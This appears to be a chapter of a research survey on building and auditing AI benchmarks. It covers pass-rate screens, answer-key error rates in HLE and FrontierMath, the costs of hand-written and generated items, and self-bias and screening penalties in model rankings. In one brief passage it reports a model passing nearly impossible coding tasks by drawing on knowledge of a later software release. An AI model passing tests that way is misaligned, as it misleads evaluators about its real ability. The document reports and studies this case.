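The easiest remedy is to set a minimum pass rate, which drops items that no model ever solves. LiveCodeBench-Plus, for example, required a combined pass rate between 5% and 75%. An answer key is more likely to be right if a model reaches the same answer independently. But a minimum pass rate also removes some of the hardest valid items. In the final round of Lai and colleagues' integral experiment, 8.7% of all candidates were valid problems that the solver had failed ten times out of ten, and a minimum pass rate would have removed them all.

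A pass also doesn't prove that an item is fair. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 90% chance of matching a wrong answer key at least once in eight attempts. An ambiguous question can have a pass rate of 50% because the model's answers are split evenly between two readings. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning contained information about the parameter from a later release of the software.

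Which models pass an item is therefore more informative than whether any model does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discarded training questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one. This is a crude version of the item response test that needs only two models.

Human review of the items that every model fails is more reliable, and it is affordable because the screen leaves fewer items to check. In the first example, with a pass rate of 99%, about 40 of 1,000 candidates remain after the screen. Reviewing them all would cost about $800, at an estimated $20 per check based on FLAME's audit times. Only about ten would be valid, so review would add roughly $80 to the cost of each accepted item.

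People have repaired screened benchmarks by checking the items that models failed. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected the clear images from those a classifier got wrong. An annotator who later checked a sample of ImageNet-A for Guo could not decide on nearly a third of the images. The annotator found wrong labels in 10% of the rest, no more than in ImageNet as a whole, though the true figure could be higher because so many images were left undecided. In another test, Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Other models' accuracy rose from 22% on the full set to 44% on the cleaned set, which was still hard.

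Software tasks take more work to review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to check the instructions, tests and model attempts in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. A builder who reviews only the tasks that models fail will tend to miss this fault.

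The last remedy is to have a stronger model solve the surviving items without seeing the key. If it reaches the same answer, the key is probably right, although strong models share some mistakes. If it disagrees, the item should not be discarded automatically. In FLAME's audit, the key was wrong for only two of the 88 questions that a strong model had missed, so discarding them all would have removed 86 good questions. If the target is already the strongest model, the builder can give it more time, tools or the reference solution, but a person must still check some of the disagreements.

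Whichever remedy builders choose, they should publish the error rate among the items that survived the screen. In the first example, an audit of a sample of the candidates before screening would find that 3% had wrong keys, even though a quarter or more of the items in the finished benchmark could be wrong.

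## How do generated benchmarks compare with hand-written ones?

People who write hard benchmarks also run a kind of pipeline. Experts propose questions, models attempt them, reviewers check them, and most proposals are left out. A hand-written benchmark therefore has a yield, a cost per accepted item and an error rate, like a generated one.

### A pipeline of people

Humanity's Last Exam is the largest example of a hand-written benchmark. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe the collection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

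Several models, including GPT-4o and o1, attempted each question before its writer could submit it. A question with an exact answer could be submitted only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still be submitted if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice.

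| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | over 70,000 | — |
| Questions that defeated them | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 46% |
| Public benchmark | 2,500 | 42% |

The yield is 3.6% of attempts, lower than for any generated benchmark with a comparable count except CHASE-MATH. The true yield per question is higher because an author could revise a question and try again, and the organisers kept some questions for a private test set.

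The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. This works out to $200 per public question, although most question writers received only a credit as co-author. Each of the 13,000 questions also had one to three reviews in the first round. If a review took only five minutes and reviewers' time was worth $50 an hour, this round would add $22 to $65 per public question.

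Five minutes is a guess with some basis in the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, which says reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take longer than five minutes. The organisers screened strictly for questions that models failed but checked the answer keys only lightly, which lets wrong keys accumulate. If every wrong key survived the screen, an error rate of 3% among the 70,000 attempts would have become about 16% among the 13,000 questions that passed.

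Phan and colleagues later had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and removed or revised questions with common faults between the two samples. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public benchmark's answers. The match with 16% is partly luck, because reviewers and organisers fixed many questions along the way. Some disagreements may also be the expert's mistake. On a subset about biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was 18% when several reviewers discussed each question, but 25% when one reviewer's disagreement was enough to flag it.

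### What a full audit found

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the author's solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and its answer were sound.

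In the second stage, two independent groups of experts proposed repairs to questions they could fix without changing what the questions tested. Models also proposed repairs, and the team's experts chose or combined the best proposals.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Many of the answer keys were wrong, though not necessarily three-quarters of them. Some repairs changed only the author's solution, which has no effect on scores, and the uncertain questions are ones that the experts couldn't settle either way. One question with a wrong key concerns a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The chance of acceptance is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the piece, up to a maximum of 1. If the same model does both jobs, the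 ratio is exactly 1. The answer in the key was less than 1 because the author had included small numerical differences between the hardware's computing routines for the two jobs.

The next table gives some models' scores before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
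|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. Dividing the first gain by the second gives roughly the share of questions that changed, because unchanged questions add nothing to the overall gain except by chance. For GPT-5.2 that share is about 10/38, or 26%, and the other models give similar figures. At least a quarter of the text-only questions therefore seem to have had a fault in the wording or the answer key, well above the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues estimated.

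After the repairs, all seven models in the published results scored higher on the changed questions than on the benchmark as a whole. Every model can fail an easy question if it is broken, so the original screen had probably kept some fairly easy questions for that reason.

One reason for caution is that models helped with the repairs. If the experts sometimes adopted an answer because several models agreed on it, scores would rise even where that answer was wrong. Zhai and colleagues had experts make the final decisions, so this is unlikely to explain gains of 30 points, but it may explain a few of those points.

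### Paid specialists make mistakes too

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, was more expensive to make. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, created it with more than 60 mathematicians, and OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and checked that a solver had less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. At launch, the best models solved under 2% of the problems.

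Epoch AI's job advertisement *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* offered $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on difficulty. It doesn't name the benchmark, but the description fits FrontierMath. Epoch AI expected a full-time writer to earn about $10,000 a month, which would mean writing 27 of the easiest problems or 8 of the hardest. Each problem would then cost between about $375 and $1,250, including the writer's share of the reviewing.

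In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated FrontierMath's error rate at about 1 in 20, based on second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

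Errors were slightly less common among the hardest problems, so those problems don't explain the jump in the error rate from 5% to 42%. In Tier 4, the research-level part, 19 of 50 problems (38%) had errors, compared with 128 of the other 300 (43%). The human reviewers had probably missed most of the errors because finding one can take as long as solving the problem. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems and detect when their answers didn't match the answer key.

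*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. If none of the faulty problems had a reachable answer, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version.

GPQA measured difficulty on people instead of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates answered 65% of these science questions correctly, while skilled non-experts managed 34% even with access to the web. The 65% doesn't show how many answers in the key are correct, because experts also make mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% is more informative, because a model would be unlikely to match the key on about 191 of 198 questions if many of its answers were wrong, although the model may have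 learned some of them in training. This evidence is available only once the benchmark is too easy to separate the best models.

### A hundred questions in six weeks

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent account of experts writing questions to challenge strong models. Between April and mid-May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote research-level questions without pay. They did most of the work at a three-day workshop with 35 participants, which comes to about one person-day per finished question.

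Five models attempted each question, and its author could continue only if at most three solved it. The author then had to write a full solution. In several cases, writing it exposed a mistake in the original answer, although nobody used the solution for grading.

After the workshop, a model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. Comparing the remaining answer keys with models' answers led to four more corrections, three of which matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answer. Even in a small project with motivated specialists, nearly a fifth of the questions may have needed some change, and models found many of the faults.

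The questions stayed hard for only a few months. In May, the best model solved 44 of the 100 in a single attempt, and all ten models failed on 41. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 91. Across all rounds of testing, models have now solved every question but one. The September models could search the web and run code, which the May models couldn't, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Stump and colleagues nevertheless conclude that exercises based on published research no longer challenge the best models much.

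### The same benchmark, written by a model

None of these cases shows how much it matters whether a person or a model writes the questions, because the benchmarks also differ in subject, rules and checks. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tried to hold these constant. They had GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA and DROP, using passages from the originals, and judged the results by the original guidelines. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as how many years passed between two events.

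Both benchmarks also include edited versions of their items. Suppose a passage says that a fire destroyed everything a man owned except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still play the guitar. If an editor changes the passage so that only the car survives, the answer goes from yes to no. A model is consistent if it answers every version correctly, which is hard to do by guessing or using shortcuts.

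The instructions written for human workers produced mostly invalid questions. Prompts designed for the model did little better at first. In samples of 16, 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions were valid. Gill and colleagues then had the model write eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each a separate call to a model.

The CondaQA and DROP filters both required questions to have a permitted type of answer. For CondaQA, a question also had to concern the negated statement, ask about an implication rather than a stated fact, and avoid repeating the negation. For DROP, the output had to be a single question that needed reasoning over more than one part of the passage and no outside knowledge. The DROP prompt also gave examples of nine kinds of reasoning and asked for a question of each kind. When the researchers tried something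 similar for CondaQA, validity fell sharply.

In larger samples, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% in its sample of 16. A prompt with a true validity rate of 88.7% would get a perfect score in a sample that size about 15% of the time, and the chance is higher when researchers try several prompts and keep the best. The edits varied more in validity. Paraphrases were mostly valid, but edits that added a reasoning step to a DROP question often weren't.

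#### What the experts preferred

The team then showed pairs of human and generated items to 16 language-processing researchers, without saying which was which, and asked which item followed the guidelines better. The researchers preferred the generated CondaQA question in 11 of 31 pairs and the human one in 10. For DROP questions, they preferred the generated one in 8 pairs and the human one in 6, with 18 ties. For DROP's added-step edits, they preferred the human version in 11 pairs and the generated one in 6.

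These numbers are close to even. The preference for generated questions looks much stronger among those that both the annotator and one of the authors considered valid, at 8 to 3 for CondaQA and 7 to 1 for DROP. But this comparison removes only the weak generated questions, not the weak human ones, so it favours the model. The results suggest that experts found the generated questions about as good as the originals. For CondaQA, they judged only 20 of 31 generated questions and 18 of 31 human ones valid.

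#### What the models found easier

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept generated items that one of them had judged valid. Three people answered each question, and the team kept it only if at least two agreed. The table gives five models' scores, first on the human-written version and then on the generated one. The DROP score measures how closely the words of an answer match the key.

| Model | CondaQA, accuracy | CondaQA, all versions right | DROP, score | DROP, question and edit both right |
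|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34 → 60 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22 → 44 |

The generated versions were mostly easier, especially for DROP. Llama-3.3-70B was the main exception. The share of CondaQA sets on which it answered every version correctly fell by almost 15 points, moving it from first to last among the five models. Qwen2.5-72B also dropped slightly on this measure. With only 44 generated CondaQA sets, each of these shares has a standard error of about seven points, so some of the changes in ranking could be chance. The models' ranking on the DROP score stayed the same.

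The DROP gap is also probably smaller than it looks, because the human-written questions in the comparison were a small and unusually hard sample. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them and 84.8 on the generated questions, a gap of 23 points. To check this, Gill and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set. It scored 83.1, which reduces the gap to less than 2 points.

Two other differences made higher scores likely on the generated questions. Requiring two people to agree on an answer removed ambiguous generated questions, but the human questions weren't filtered this way. DROP's original writers also had to produce questions that an early reading-comprehension model couldn't answer, while GPT-4-Turbo had no such requirement. The evidence that the generated questions were easier is therefore stronger for CondaQA, where the human sample resembled the full benchmark. CondaQA's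 generated questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human ones.

Evaluating the questions cost more than generating them. The preference study cost $256, and the 1,242 human answers used to compare difficulty cost $1,744, or about $1.40 each. Anyone revising the prompts to get harder questions would have to pay for new human answers after each change.

### Do later pipelines close the gap?

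Two objections to this study are that it used a single model from April 2024 and that it asked the model for valid questions rather than hard ones. Gill and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step prompts that made the questions valid also made them easier. Later pipelines use much stronger models, and many measure difficulty and keep only the items that are hard enough.

Models scored far lower on *BenchEvolver*'s derived problems than on the hard, human-written seed problems, and expert programmers rated the derived problems slightly clearer. But the target models already solved the seed problems, so the comparison doesn't show that the derived problems are harder than those an expert would write today with access to the same models.

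Generation did worse when the human-written problems were still hard. In *VeRA*, the hardened variants were easier on average than the olympiad-level originals. Among the pipelines without seed problems, FLAME produced questions that were easy for the model that generated them, and CHASE-QA's questions were hard because of their long documents, not because of the knowledge or ideas they required.

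Building on human work isn't a defect in itself, because hand-written questions do it too. The questions in Leipzig grew out of published research, and Humanity's Last Exam accepted new combinations of published results. How far a new question goes beyond its source matters more. The evidence so far suggests that pipelines can go well beyond a problem that models already solve, but that specialists still have a better record of writing questions that are hard from the start.

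### Cost, errors and the rest

The table sets hand-written and generated benchmarks side by side. Few of the comparisons are on equal terms.

| | Hand-written | Generated | Compared on equal terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | Nothing but travel, up to about $1,250 | Mostly under $1 in API charges, plus about $20 for an expert check | No |
| Time | Weeks to months | Hours to days, after designing the pipeline | No |
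| Errors found | About 2% (GSM8K) to 42% (FrontierMath) | Up to 3% (FLAME) to about 12% (AutoCodeBench) | No |
| Difficulty | High when new, even for the best models | Ranges from nearly solved to hard | Partly: CondaQA and DROP, and seeds against derived problems |
| Coverage | Follows the contributors' interests | Follows the source material | No |
| Naturalness | Can suffer when authors write to defeat models | Can suffer from long chains and decoys | In small studies, with similar ratings |
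| Renewal | New authors or another workshop | Another run of the pipeline | No |

Generated benchmarks cost less than hand-written ones, but much of the saving disappears for the hardest questions because experts still have to check them. An expert needed about 24 minutes to check a FLAME question. Checking a FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours, and a five-hour review at $50 an hour costs $250. Having a model write the problem saves the author's fee but not the cost of this review. If reviewers reject three problems out of four, as they did with SkillGenBench's tasks, the review would cost $1,000 per accepted problem. Models can do part of the review, as they did for FrontierMath and in Leipzig, but they can review human-written problems equally well.

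Generated benchmarks have lower reported error rates than hand-written ones, but the rates are not directly comparable. FLAME's questions are much easier than those of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts and strong models also reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath after release, while most generated benchmarks have been checked only once, on about 100 items. FrontierMath's known error rate rose from 5% to 42% when a better check became available. A similar review of a hard generated benchmark might find many more errors than its builders reported.

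The coverage of a hand-written benchmark depends on its contributors, while that of a generated one depends on its source material. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and 36 of the 100 Leipzig questions involve algebraic geometry, one of the contributors' main fields. A pipeline can cover a textbook chapter by chapter, as FLAME did, but it has trouble with knowledge that nobody has written down. Phan and colleagues deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments. A pipeline could hardly have produced such questions from published text, but they are also the hardest for anyone else to check.

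Hand-written questions can also be unnatural. Many of the question writers in Leipzig reworded their questions after seeing the models' replies, even when the questions had already passed the test. CHASE acknowledges that some of its items use unnatural language. Adjusting a question until models fail may make it unlike anything a mathematician or a customer would ask, no matter who adjusts it.

The strongest argument for generating benchmarks is that they are easier to renew. *VeRA* can produce new versions of a problem at almost no cost, while another workshop like the one in Leipzig would take about a hundred working days. Humanity's Last Exam received thousands of late submissions, which its organisers reviewed by hand to make a second private test set, and they plan a regularly updated version. But running a pipeline again makes a benchmark hard again only if the pipeline can still produce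 problems that the newest models fail, and the same is true of human authors. Many of the mathematicians in Leipzig would have preferred to use their current, unpublished research, but the rules excluded it because failing a problem only for lack of the source material doesn't show that a model reasons badly.

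## Do generated benchmarks rank models fairly?

A benchmark with correct answer keys can still rank models in the wrong order. Pipelines built from language models can distort a ranking in two opposite ways. The generator may write questions that it handles unusually well, which raises its score relative to other models. Researchers call this self-bias. A failure screen keeps the questions that a target model got wrong, which lowers that model's score relative to models not used in the screening.

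### A model's rank on its own test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a translation benchmark. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three models translated them, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. The researchers converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. They define self-bias as

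self-bias = the model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests.

The table gives average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, and the self-bias calculated from them. A negative self-bias means that a model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
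| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Claude, the calculation is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550. Every model comes first on its own test, and Claude comes last on the other two. If the three translations always had different ranks, the ranks would average 2. These averages are much lower, so the graders must often have tied several translations for first place. A gap of half a rank may therefore reflect a small difference in quality.

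Xu and colleagues separated the effect of writing the source texts from that of grading the translations by replacing the model as grader with MetricX-QE, a program that scores translations. Claude's self-bias shrank from −0.550 to −0.093, so most of it had come from grading. GPT's shrank only from −0.294 to −0.239. In the reverse test, the models graded translations of texts written by people, and GPT's self-bias was −0.44, larger than the −0.294 measured when it both wrote and graded. The two effects therefore don't simply add up for GPT, although the paper describes them as compounding.

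A model can have an advantage on texts it wrote itself because it relies on a few habitual patterns in languages it knows poorly. Gemini repeated at least ten four-word sequences in 22.3% of its texts and GPT did so in 5.8%, but Claude did so in none. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than competing models translated them.

Having a model write the answer along with the question can also make a test easier. When Gemini wrote only a text in Bemba, the translations had an average MetricX score of 8.49, where lower is better. When it wrote the text together with an English translation, the score was 2.73, apparently because it avoided sentences it couldn't translate.

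The proposed remedy is to generate four times as many texts as needed and keep the most varied quarter. Compared with keeping a random quarter, and with MetricX as grader, this changed self-bias from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. The gains for Gemini and GPT are modest. When the models also did the grading, the remedy had no significant effect for GPT.

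These results may not apply to the benchmarks that most pipelines produce. Translation has no single correct answer, and the strong effects appeared when the models wrote in languages with little training data. When they wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, every self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.15. In a separate test with open-ended chat prompts in English, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, but GPT's was −0.205, close to its −0.218 in Bemba. The measure also treats the results from only two other models as correct. If both are biased against the third model, an unbiased result from the third looks like self-bias.

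### Wrong keys that suit their author

A benchmark with fixed answer keys has no grader to flatter anyone, but its author can still have an advantage. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared seven models' scores on tests they had generated with their scores on human-written ones. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the team divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

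self-bias = (own score / average score) on the model's own test − (own score / average score) on the human-written test.

A positive self-bias means that a model scores higher, relative to the average, on its own test than on the human-written one. For example, if a model scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one, and the average is 60% on both, its self-bias is 66/60 − 60/60 = 0.1. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

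The team then tested the possible causes one at a time. To test the effect of style, they had each model reword human-written questions and left the answer keys unchanged. To test the effect of topic choice, they kept the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them, as a stand-in for people. To test the effect of wrong answer keys, they had the model answer human-written questions and used its answers as the key.

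| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three effects add up to more than the total self-bias, so they aren't fully separate. But wrong answer keys are clearly the largest cause. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key often makes the same mistake when taking the test, and gets credit for it.

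Suppose 12 of the 100 answer keys in a test are wrong, which is close to the rate o3-mini found in these generated tests. The model that wrote the test correctly answers 80 of the 88 questions with correct keys and repeats its mistakes on 8 of the other 12, so it scores 88%. An equally good model that matches only two of the wrong keys scores 82%. A perfect model also scores 88%, because its correct answers to the other 12 questions are marked wrong.

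### Mixing several authors

Silencer, the remedy from the same paper, uses several generators, which pool their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Each generator reviews its answer keys after seeing how the others answered. Silencer then combines the generators' tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test.

| Mathematics tests | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
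|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With shared topics, rewording and key review | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Combined with Silencer's weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the tests. If three generators each write a third of the questions, each generator's advantage should fall to about a third of its original size, even if no questions are changed. With equal weights, the measured self-bias was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven, at least as low as this dilution would predict.

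Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full system reduced self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833, but used about 30% more tokens. A model outside the pool may still be at a disadvantage against the generators, because it wrote none of the questions. The weights could also make a shared bias worse, because they reward agreement with the majority.

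### What a correlation of 0.97 can hide

BenchMaker, an earlier system from the same team, seems to give much better results with only one generator. GPT-4o mini writes questions from a short description of a subject, checking each step as it goes. It then answers each question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and chooses one. The prompt also includes its hardest earlier questions as examples to surpass.

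The first version of *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reported a correlation of 0.967 between 12 models' scores on the generated test and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a large human-written test of many academic subjects. The published version (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.969 over 21 models. An item cost half a cent and took 23 seconds to produce. The researchers checked 80 items by hand and found that six had a wrong answer key or a confusing question.

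The figure can't show whether the test favours the model that wrote it, GPT-4o mini, because that model isn't among the 21 on the list. Those 21 also differ so widely in ability, from models with 1.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with several hundred billion, that almost any sensible test would put most of them in the right order.

An invented example shows how little a high correlation can reveal about the top of a ranking.

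| Model | Human-written test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 80% |
| B | 82% | 82% |
| C | 80% | 84% |
| D | 50% | 52% |
| E | 30% | 28% |
| F | 10% | 12% |

The generated test reverses the top three models, yet the Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.996. Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that models influence it to different extents depending on the size of their scores. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models and gives 0.77 here, but it can be misleading too. With nine weaker models in the right order instead of three, it would be 0.97, even with the top three still reversed.

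Chance alone can reverse models with similar scores. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark study on tables of data, gives the expected agreement between two independent benchmarks about the order of a pair of models as

agreement = erf²(Δ√*N* / 2σ),

where Δ is the true gap between the models, *N* is the number of items in each benchmark, and σ measures how much a model's score varies from item to item. The function erf rises from 0 to 1, so agreement is 0 when the order is a coin toss and 1 when it is certain. For pass-or-fail items that the models solve about 80% of the time, σ is about 0.4. With 500 items in each benchmark, the two give the same order about 95% of the time if the true gap is five points, but only about 66% of the time if it is two. This is true even if neither benchmark is biased.

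Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of them and found that they agreed less on how to rank models with neighbouring ranks than on how to rank models chosen at random. Their top three models almost never matched. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but one model came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes.

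A high correlation also has to be compared with a baseline, because models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. BenchMaker's correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro is well above both, but part of it surely reflects the models' general ability rather than a close match between the two benchmarks.

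The Silencer experiments are a harder test of BenchMaker. They used a different group of models, including all the generators, and only 50 questions per subject instead of 500. The average correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.68. The smaller tests explain some of the drop, since BenchMaker's own correlation fell from 0.969 with 500 questions to 0.898 with 125. The choice of models probably explains much of the rest.

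BenchMaker's paper also argues that wrong keys don't affect the order of two models. If a share *K* of the keys is wrong, and both models match those keys equally often, the wrong keys shrink the gap between the models but can't reverse it. This assumption fails when one of the models wrote the keys. If model A matches a share *p*ₐ of the wrong keys and model B a share *p*ᵦ, the expected gap in their scores is

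(1 − *K*)(θₐ − θᵦ) + *K*(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ),

where θ is each model's accuracy on sound items. In the earlier example, *K* is 0.12, the author matches 8 of the 12 wrong keys, and its rival matches 2. The second term is then 0.06, so the author stays ahead unless its rival is at least 6.8 points better on the sound items. That is more than the gap between many leading models.

Self-bias matters less when the models being compared differ widely in ability and none of them wrote the test. In Bemba, the three leading models in the study by Xu and colleagues all ranked three weaker open models in the same order. A cheap generated benchmark may therefore be good enough for choosing between small models but unreliable for identifying the best leading model.

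### The penalty for screening

A failure screen can rank the target model below an equally good one. Suppose models A, B and C each fail 200 of 1,000 valid problems, and each model fails the same 200 on every run. Any two models share 120 failures, and all three share 90.

| Problems kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those that A fails | 200 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
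| Those that A or B fails | 280 | 29% | 29% | 46% |

Adding B to the screen makes the comparison between A and B fair, but C now beats both only because it was not used in the screen. In practice, A would score above zero on a fresh attempt but would still be behind.

The most thorough experiment on this question predates current language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models and four human-written test sets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples.

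Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers had used it for the filter. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. The filter and the test used separately trained copies of a model, so the penalty affected anything built from the same base model and wasn't just a repeat of the same failures. Excluding only the exact model used for the filter may therefore not be enough, because a later version from the same developer could share many of its weaknesses.

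The choice of filter also changed how the models not used for filtering ranked against each other. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. With the scores so close together, a few examples could change a model's rank. The filters also kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on doubtful labels.

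Human writers can cause the same problem when they write questions to defeat one model. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the writers targeted RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on those rounds scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa scored clearly worse. They had fewer such datasets to study, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on filtering.

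### Screening current language models

Current benchmarks still select problems that existing models fail. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. Its Apex set has 12 competition problems that none of the leading models tested in August 2025 could solve. The set excludes problems that those models solved but not problems that newer models can solve, so comparing the two groups will tend to exaggerate progress.

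*MATH-Beyond* (2025) shows how much the choice of screen affects which problems remain. Its full set has 181 problems that at least one model failed in all 1,024 attempts. Only 41 of these were beyond all the base models, which researchers usually start from in further training. The benchmark also lists each model's failures separately. This suits its purpose of testing whether training helps a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but a list made from one model's failures would be a poor way to compare that model with others.

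The penalty was only about a point for *BenchEvolver*'s two target models, but one of them had also written the problems, so self-bias may have hidden part of its penalty.

The two distortions don't reliably cancel out, however. When the model that wrote a test also screens it, as GPT-4o-mini did for CHASE-MATH, the screen tends to remove items where the model repeats its own wrong answer key, because those count as passes. These items are the main source of the model's advantage, so the screen removes most of the self-bias and then adds a penalty.

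### How to make the ranking fairer

Using several generators is the best-supported precaution against self-bias, and even an equal mixture removes most of the bias. Checking the answer keys with other models or with code is also worthwhile, since wrong keys cause most of the advantage a model has on questions it wrote.

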